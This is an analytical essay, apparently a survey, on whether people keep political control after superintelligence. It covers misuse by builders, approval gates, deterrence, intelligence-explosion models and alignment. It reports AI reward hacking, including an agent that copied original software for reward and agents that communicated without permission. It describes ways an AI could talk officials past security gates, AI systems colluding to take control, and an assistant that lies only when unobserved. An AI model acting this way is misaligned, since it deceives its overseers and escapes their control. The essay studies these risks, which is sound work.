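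On this view, human political control survives superintelligence in every case, even under a world dictator. Whether popular control survives depends heavily on who builds it. A one-party state that won the race to build it would be unlikely to introduce elections, while a democracy might keep them if its safeguards held.

Even then, only the builder's own citizens would be sure of a vote. Gultasli cited an essay in which Davidson suggests that the United States might eventually produce 99 per cent of world GDP. American voters could remove a president who commanded such an economy, but Dutch or Brazilian voters could not, even though his decisions might matter more to them than their own governments' decisions. A democratic lead could therefore preserve popular control in one country and weaken it in most others.

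Davidson proposes that Europe bargain for access while it still has something to offer. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced AI chips, and it has no close competitor. He also suggests giving allied governments "kill switches" for American data centres, so that the United States could not cut them off without losing the use of its own systems. Washington seems unlikely to agree to this unless it badly needs the allies.

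### Why obedience makes misuse easier

The natural response to the argument that no builder keeps control is to make AI systems more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this probably makes catastrophic misuse more likely. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, which is close to obedience. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his instructions, so a method that makes systems follow instructions also helps him.

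People who hold this view point to methods that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method works whoever the raters are and whatever they prefer. Developers can use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the result. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, and can be used to make the model less honest as well as more honest. A system that accepts correction from outside will also accept it from a person with bad aims.

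Users can usually only try to get around a model's restrictions through prompts, but the builder can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call misuse by designers the most straightforward case. The designers may be acting under pressure from a government or a dictator.

In principle, the builder need not end up ruling. A builder could align a system with everyone's interests, but someone with access might later retrain it to serve himself. A superhuman agent with the firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, and could refuse even its own builder. But this means the surest protection against a corrupt builder is a system that its builder can't redirect, which is also what people who fear losing control to AI want to avoid.

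More obedience could still be good for democracy overall. In the earlier illustration, people have a 30 per cent chance of still governing with a careful builder and a 10 per cent chance with a hasty one. If someone becomes dictator in half of the cases where people still govern, the careful builder raises the risk of dictatorship from 5 to 15 per cent, but it also raises the chance of popular control from 5 to 15 per cent. However, less obedience could be better for popular control if disobedient systems often left politics alone.

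Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about governance, because many measures reduce both the risk that a system disobeys and the risk that people misuse it. Slowing a race between builders gives them less reason to cut corners and gives regulators more time. Independent risk assessments before release could catch both problems. Publishing a system for anyone to download is harder to judge, because it prevents a monopoly but also lets many more people misuse the system.

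### Whether the builder would be giving the orders

The view that the builder decides who rules assumes that the systems obey and that the builder can direct what it owns. Aguirre denies both assumptions. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world that now has no ruler. But they write that if superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

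People planning a coup would be especially exposed to this danger. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A dictator who replaced soldiers and officials because they might refuse his orders would also lose people who could have helped him shut down a system that turned against him.

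Systems that obeyed during the coup might not keep obeying afterwards either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system whose goals match its owner's now from one whose goals keep matching as the owner's change. A dictator who took over a country with the first kind might find that the systems kept to his old policy when he changed his mind. By then he would have no human army or civil service to carry out the new one.

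## The view that people go on governing

People might still govern even if superintelligence is only partly obedient, because the systems couldn't take power or had no reason to. For example, a system might ignore a dictator's new orders without trying to run the country itself. Hardly anyone defends this view as a whole. Its support comes from separate arguments about control, war, rivalry between AI systems and the motives of powerful agents. These arguments bear on h, the chance that people govern even though the systems disobey. Every builder will lose control only if h is near zero.

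### Intelligence without power

Aguirre thinks companies and states are racing towards superhuman AI because they believe that intelligence is power. He doesn't dispute that intelligence is power, only that the AI's owner would keep the power.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the claim that superintelligence would end human political control whoever builds it. They split intelligence into capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. People became powerful mainly through tools and organisations. A system could therefore be extremely capable and still have little power if nobody gave it money, machines or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. The methods are mostly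 familiar, such as audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

Some people who worry about AI takeover accept part of this argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) accepts that human control over other species has limits and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control, which weakens Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. But Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, perhaps better than people do. The distinction between capability and power therefore protects people only while they can deny AI systems those means.

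Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could improve itself very quickly, though the distinction doesn't depend on this. A bigger difficulty is that they weren't trying to describe a world with superintelligence. According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and say that their division of labour between people and AI does not apply to it. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no use in picturing a more distant future. Their distinction is useful, but someone else has to show that it would still matter if superintelligence arrived.

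### Physical keys and slow experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, argues for this view in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He defines control as the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access, and intelligence as the ability to choose better hypotheses to test, given the same knowledge. On these definitions, a very intelligent system might understand a power station perfectly and still have no way to operate it.

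A superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments. If it needed a new material or weapon to take power, it would have to test its ideas, and thinking faster does not make a physical test finish sooner. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

Luuk illustrates this with a simple model. An agent picks hypotheses from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive pick is

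β + (1 − β)·r

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. Their chances of picking a productive hypothesis are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence finds them 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. In Luuk's simulations, the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one, because each physical test took 100 times as long.

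The ceiling of 9 comes from the chosen values of β, which nobody has measured. If the ordinary agent's β were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. A real superintelligence might also think of hypotheses outside the pool or design quicker tests. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration, not as an empirical model of real systems.

The simulations also include gates, steps at which the agent must wait for authorisation. In the digital setting, adding ten gates cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that gates slow a superintelligence disproportionately, since it wastes so little time elsewhere. But the ratio can mislead, because it falls even when both agents are delayed by the same amount. If an ordinary agent needs 860 days and a superintelligence needs 100, and both must also wait 322 days for permission, the advantage drops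 from 8.6 times to 2.8, but the superintelligence still finishes 760 days earlier.

A better reason for requiring people to authorize a system's actions is that somebody can refuse. Luuk wants critical actions to require a physical key or the approval of several people, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". He admits that this does little where no such requirement exists, as with automatic financial transfers, where a system could act before anyone responded.

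Even if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, as a sceptic might say, gates would not necessarily fail. The superintelligence would also have to get the information and access needed to exploit the flaw, and act before people closed it. Whether it could do this depends on how people had built the particular gate, so the objection only lowers the chance that gates hold. Luuk goes further and concedes that, if the sceptic is right, restricting control is futile in the end and only the systems' own aims can protect people.

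### The people who guard the gates

A system that can't get past a security control may be able to persuade someone with access to let it through. Experiments have found that chatbots can be at least as persuasive as people.

This evidence counts against gates, though only indirectly. People can usually change their opinions with little consequence and without a colleague's consent, whereas an official who hands over a launch key breaks the law and may have to convince a second official to do the same. Luuk proposes separating duties and confirming requests through an independent channel, so that no single conversation is enough. If a system had an even chance of persuading each of three officials, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three one time in eight. But it could try again, and an argument that worked on one official might well work on the others.

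Persuasion of this kind only makes a gate less likely to hold. A more serious problem arises if the officials depend on the system for the facts they need to judge its request. A second signature adds little if both officials read the same AI-written briefing. Such dependence undermines the logic of the argument, because a gate gives people control only if they can judge for themselves what they are letting through. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reports that Narayanan himself has described AI systems to which chief executives could defer on most or all big decisions. In a company run that way, an AI system could choose nearly everything that the people at the gates approved.

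Organisations that use AI systems may also decide that they don't want people to approve the systems' actions. An army that requires two officers to approve every drone strike, for example, may lose to one that doesn't. Luuk acknowledges that companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems broad access and remove approvals that cause delay, and his simulations leave out competitive races. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues more broadly that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems become more capable.

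This reply doesn't refute the distinction between intelligence and control. It is a prediction that people will hand over control because they benefit from doing so, which makes lasting gates less likely but not impossible. States kept strict controls on launching nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War, despite intense rivalry, partly because an unauthorised launch would have been disastrous for the state that owned the missile. Governments could also agree to keep the same gates and check each other's compliance, which is roughly what Brundage wants. Even if people remove a gate, the change need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to take them back and the means to replace the system.

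### Nuclear deterrence against a superintelligence

Gates inside one country would not stop an attack by another, but James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that nuclear weapons still could. He writes about artificial general intelligence, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence.

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, so a richer state with better weapons can't simply conquer it. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear attack. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

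To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could not realistically test the whole plan beforehand. If a plan required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds.

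Even without its own superintelligence, the defender could cheaply reduce its rival's chances of a successful attack. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose between attack plans by tossing a coin. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, as smugglers now bring in drugs. Human government might survive this way, but in a very dangerous world. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence would bring their own risks.

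Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, both of the Carnegie Endowment, took a similar view in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. They think AI would give a state only limited dominance as long as its rivals could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that nuclear weapons would only buy time, because a state without a comparable AI industry could not improve its forces quickly enough and would eventually lose its power to deter. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Both papers dispute a forecast about technology, and so give reasons to think deterrence is less likely to last. Fearon himself names an exception that undermines an assumption of deterrence, that the people who command the weapons make their own decisions. If an AI system could brainwash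 or extort those people, he isn't sure what anyone could do.

Deterrence also assumes that the attacker has something to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. A threat to cities might not deter such a system, although it would need data centres and power stations, which are large, fixed targets. Retaliation would also kill people in a country that had already lost control of its systems. Missiles are no use to a government that has let AI into its ministries and can no longer refuse what the AI proposes. Deterrence therefore helps most if one country's systems escape control while other countries are still running their own affairs. In that case, people might go on governing most of the world after they had stopped governing the country that built superintelligence.

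### Balance among many AI systems

Several companies and states might build superintelligence at about the same time. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers a world in which many AI systems compete and none can overcome the rest. People could ally with some systems against others, and use weaker systems that they still controlled to narrow the gap with stronger ones. A system that tried to seize power by force would then take a substantial risk. Systems that cared about people might also set up institutions to restrain those that didn't.

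But the AI systems could make a deal with each other that excludes people. In the eighteenth century, Austria, Prussia and Russia were wary of each other, and they kept the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland. Bales suggests that AI systems could sign a binding contract to take control together and use that control to promote every member's goals. Even systems with modest goals might join if taking control were easy enough. Whether they would include people depends partly on what people could offer, and on whether AI systems had better ways of making agreements with each other than with humans.

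One reply is that even if a balance among AI systems keeps any one of them from ruling, it doesn't follow that people rule. The argument needs a further premise, such as that some of the systems actively support human government, or that people control something the systems can't easily replace. Either might be true for a while. But if the systems came from the same developer or had similar training, they might all fail in the same way, and there would be less of a balance to begin with.

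### Power to act and power over people

Bales also questions the inference that powerful AI would leave people powerless. He distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. When a researcher cures cancer, she gains power-to through money and influence, and her patients gain it through extra years of life. The usual argument is that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. That argument concerns power-to, so it doesn't follow that people would have less power-to or that the systems would rule them.

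If people did lose power, it could happen in different ways. Bales uses "domination" for AI systems holding illegitimate power over people, and "incapacitation" for people losing the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build good lives. "Disenfranchisement" means humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation.

Disenfranchisement comes closest to the end of human political control, but even disenfranchised people could go on governing themselves. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened afterwards. But parliaments on Earth might still make laws, and people would still obey or repeal them.

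AI systems might leave people this much because they would lose too much by taking it. Even the winner of a war loses a lot, and countries often get what they want from each other by trade. Bales thinks an AI system might likewise prefer to pay people for their work, especially if an attack could lead them to shut it down or bring rival systems in against it. In his galaxy example, human weapons that could survive a first strike might make the Earth not worth taking. Fearon's argument about deterrence would then apply to AI systems as well as states.

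Trade depends on people having something to sell. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to dominate people, as weaker systems are not, but weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Systems above the zone have little reason to dominate people, but they also have little reason to trade with them. Superintelligence would be above the zone almost by definition, so this reply undermines the trade argument as applied to superintelligence.

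Such systems might ignore people, as people ignore most other species. What happens to people would then depend largely on what Bales calls the scope of the systems' goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal might advise on one trade within the next minute, while one with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, forever. The narrow goal needs few resources, but the broad one gives the system a reason to take land, energy and materials without limit. People could then lose what they need to live, even if the system had no goal of ruling them. This possibility makes it less likely that people would be left in peace. How much less likely depends on which goals the systems turn out to have, which Bales considers unsettled, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

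Even if the systems leave people alone, a government that exists only because a stronger party doesn't bother to remove it may not have the final say. Some philosophers would say its citizens are already dominated, because the power to interfere is enough for domination. Finland after 1945 kept its elections and its parliament but took care not to provoke the Soviet Union. Most people would say Finns governed Finland, though less freely than Swedes governed Sweden. A human government beside an indifferent superintelligence might be in a similar position, if it could still refuse a demand.

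### How high h could be

Let s be the chance that disobedient systems try to take over government, or the resources it depends on. Let b be the chance that people keep governing despite such an attempt. If people also keep governing whenever there is no attempt, then

h = (1 − s) + s·b

Even if every attempt succeeds, h is below 5 per cent only when s is above 95 per cent. Bales's doubts about limitless goals are reasons to think s is lower. Gates, deterrence and rival systems mostly raise b. If s is 80 per cent and b is 10 per cent, h is 28 per cent. If s rises to 98 per cent, h falls to about 12 per cent, and most of that comes from attempts that fail. Gates therefore matter most to people who expect almost every disobedient system to seek power.

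The formula probably overstates the chance that people go on governing. A capable system would tend to wait until it expected to win, so attempts would come mostly where the defences were weak, and b would be lower than the average strength of the defences suggests. People might also give up control even if no system tried to take it, because their competitors had already given it up.

Human government would also have to last. A set of gates with a 99 per cent chance of holding in any one year has only about a 60 per cent chance of holding for 50 years, and less if competitors keep finding reasons to remove them.

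## Would AI-run AI research create systems too capable to govern?

If AI systems took over AI research, safeguards that might have held for decades could have to withstand decades' worth of advances within a few years. The first premise of the argument that no builder keeps control is that this recursive process produces superintelligence. Governments would have much less to fear if the process stalled early, or if it produced systems that were brilliant at programming but mediocre at everything else.

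AI researchers have been divided on this for years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, asked them about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, and the answers had hardly changed since 2016.

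### How the loop works

The loop begins when AI systems suggest a change in how a company trains its models. They test the change on small models, and if it works, the company uses it to train the next large one. That model needs less computing power to do the same work, so the company can run more copies of it on the chips it already owns. The extra copies then look for further changes.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this mechanism. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

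But ideas also get harder to find as research goes on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions that developers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, an easy gain that nobody can make twice. The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

Economists often express this with a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that the company's hardware is fixed and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

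2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is because each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large does it.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
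| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. When r is 0.5, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. When r is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is 2, the doublings speed up so much that an unlimited number of them would take only about 20 months in total. Efficiency would then be infinite, which is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before that point.

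The model keeps r constant, although easy improvements may run out. It leaves out the time needed to train a new system and the chips needed for experiments. It also measures the amount of AI labour but not how intelligent the AI is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. A thousand times as many AI researchers might well find a way to build a more intelligent system, but the equations don't show that they would.

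### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, estimates that each year AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the staff of leading AI companies has multiplied by about 2.4. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

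The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The main one uses the prices of freely downloadable models to estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. These prices cover a short period and few models, and they may not reflect what the leading companies can do internally.

Tadepalli compares his result with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column of the next table shows the simple model's result for each central estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

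| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | about 10 years |
| Mainly the cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 4 years |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | about 3 years |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | just under 3 years |
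| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 21 months |

All but one of the ranges for r include 1, the boundary between growth speeding up and slowing down. The central estimates differ enough to mean either a decade of change or less than two years of it, and nobody can yet measure r well enough to choose between them. Ord adds that even a good measurement would only show how the loop behaved over the period measured, and growth could still take off or fizzle out afterwards.

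A single r also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore distinguishes AI's efficiency from its capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

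Tadepalli estimates capability using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the longest tasks an AI system can complete at least half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs humans. On this estimate, capability is growing more than fast enough for an explosion, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle. But the 60 per cent figure is based on only 96 tasks, and a task that takes a person a month may be hard for reasons other than its length.

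Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it grew most slowly and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

### Chips, experiments and factories

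Tadepalli's calculation deliberately excludes the chips that researchers use for training and experiments. This could matter a great deal, because a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

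Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Their main model suggested that extra researchers can do so quite easily. Another model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips. The data on wages and computing were too limited to settle which model is right.

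Both results could be partly true. Clever researchers can learn a lot from small experiments if what works in a small model also works in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that it often doesn't, and that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips might find excellent methods that they could not yet use.

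AI systems could help make more chips as well as better software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish explosions by which parts of AI development feed back into AI progress. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own software. In an "AI-technology" explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a "full-stack" explosion, it also builds the factories and machines that produce them. The two that involve hardware could still happen if software progress stalled. They would probably start more slowly, because new factories take years to build, but they might become very fast.

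Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. The near-secret explosion that Davidson warned about would be a software explosion. Governments would find a full-stack explosion easier to notice and stop, because factories need land, electricity and permits. Ordinary citizens can already obstruct this kind of growth too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

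### Limits on speed and ability

In the example where r is 2, the tenth doubling takes about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. By the twentieth, AI systems would have to design, train and test their successors within hours. Ord calls the time needed to go round the loop the "generation time". He shows that, however much each generation improves on the last, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely.

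Progress could be fast even with a minimum generation time. If each generation doubles efficiency but takes at least a month, the steps in the same example reach that limit after about 18 months. Efficiency then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold each year. Ord imagines an explosion that accelerates until it reaches a machine speed like this, continues at that pace for a while, and then levels off.

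The level at which an intelligence explosion stops matters more for government than the exact shape of its growth curve. Ord lists several limits that might apply before a system becomes as intelligent as anything can be, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict chaotic systems. So an explosion might stop well short of an all-knowing machine, though the resulting system could still be far more capable than any human organisation.

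In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that defenders of this claim have not justified their assumptions about growth. For example, Bostrom suggested that an AI system might become much more intelligent by taking in far more data. Thorstad accepts that this could help, but points out that humanity as a whole already has the knowledge in that data and hasn't become superintelligent.

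This reply is strongest against the idea that a system could leap ahead simply by reading. It is weaker against a system that could combine everything it had read, since no person can read all of medicine and engineering. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply the kind of support Thorstad found missing, but they fall on both sides of 1, so they have not supplied much so far. The weakness of this evidence does not show that an explosion won't happen. A system might also become too capable to govern if it could out-plan a ministry, even without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

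Cunningham and colleagues raise a different possibility, that AI systems might become extraordinarily good at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Computers can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise these tasks millions of times, but they can't practise negotiating a treaty in the same way. The systems this process produces might therefore solve famous problems in mathematics but remain poor at judging what voters or foreign governments would do.

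Such a system would not be a superintelligence, so the first premise would be false, at least for a time. But a narrow system could be politically dangerous if it were good enough at hacking or weapons design. It might also discover a better way of learning and use it to acquire the abilities it lacked.

Progress on AI itself could stall for a similar reason. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind, with fast gains until the remaining step limits further progress. The spurt would continue only if AI learned to improve that step too.

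### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic sorted its AI research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, its systems completed 26 per cent of the work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days, and claimed to have built an "automated research intern".

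This change is very fast, but people still supervise the work and decide what to research, so it isn't recursive. Both companies also assessed their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Automating a high share of the work may not speed up progress much if the remaining work is the hard part. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

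Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and has historically taken about a doubling of research effort. So the loop can sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points make AI useful enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more research per point.

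They then estimated how much each point now adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, AI may not have helped programmers at all, and a well-known study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the 15 per cent needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably exaggerated, so the true figure may be even lower.

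But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold, they added about 9 per cent each. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think that the loop wasn't sustaining itself in 2026, but it doesn't rule out the loop doing so soon.

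Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful for research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but this measures how much computing the AI used, not how useful its work was.

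Forecasters have disagreed too. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in "effective compute", a measure combining hardware and software progress, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, since a system could build its successor without making progress much faster.

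### How much speed politics can stand

Even a steady tenfold speed-up in AI progress, with no intelligence explosion, would put great pressure on governments. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose AI. If AI had been developing ten times as fast, legislators would have faced 33 years' worth of progress in those 40 months.

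Courts and treaties can be just as slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention took many years to negotiate, opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. In the simple model, an American president's four-year term would allow about ten doublings even if r were only 1.07. If r were 2, the explosion could begin and end within the two years between congressional elections.

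Governments can also act quickly when they have to. Within a day, a judge can order a company to stop something, and governments have rescued banks over a weekend. A government could probably order a halt to AI-run AI research much faster than it could agree on rules for it. But it might fail to do so if the research were secret, or if no official already had the legal power to stop it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments prepare these powers in advance. It proposes putting auditors inside AI companies, limiting how fast capabilities may grow, and monitoring risky experiments so that someone can stop them, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Ord suggests also requiring companies to report their generation times. A speed limit would help institutions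 most if every leading company had to obey it, which would probably require a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they might use to capture the slow institutions meant to restrain them.

If AI improved itself more slowly, society would have more time to learn. Ord worries that big jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. If each generation took two years, a regulator could study one model's failures before the next arrived, and voters could punish a government that had ignored them. Regulators might also use AI to work faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists better collective decision-making among the possible benefits of rapid progress.

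However, "slow" may still be very fast by historical standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even without a software feedback loop, AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once it can do a meaningful share of human researchers' work. This same tenfold speed-up would affect weapons, medicine and energy as well as AI. Institutions might have years to adapt to better AI systems and still be overwhelmed by what those systems invented.

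Slower recursive self-improvement wouldn't by itself make AI systems easier to understand. Officials would need to use the extra time to build trustworthy ways to check AI advice, while the systems were still simple enough to test those methods on. Otherwise, ministries would only have longer to become dependent on AI.

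## Would the systems do what their builder wants?

A builder with years to test its systems would still need them to do what it intended. Developers train a modern AI system on huge numbers of examples and keep adjusting it until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its rules line by line as programmers do for a tax program. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making such a system pursue the aims its developers intended. The chance that the systems obey, o, depends on whether a builder could solve this problem for superintelligence.

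### Why training may not instil the builder's aims

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, but the score only stands in for what the developers want. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives the famous example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

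A more recent agent was asked to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward. It had considered in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, then went ahead. The agent seems to have had some idea of what its developers wanted, so a better understanding of the task might not have helped. Developers can score more carefully, but they can only penalise shortcuts they have thought of, and a more capable system will find others.

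Training can also go wrong when the score is perfect, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company catches and punishes every lie its assistant tells during training. An assistant whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to avoid getting caught will earn the same rewards. They will start to behave differently only when a lie could go unnoticed, which may not happen until the assistant is more capable than its supervisors.

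OpenAI describes a milder case from its own training, in which it taught agents to work together through an approved tool. It wanted them to cooperate only when they had permission, but in rare cases agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate when it was useful. OpenAI believes that these agents had generalised from the approved teamwork.

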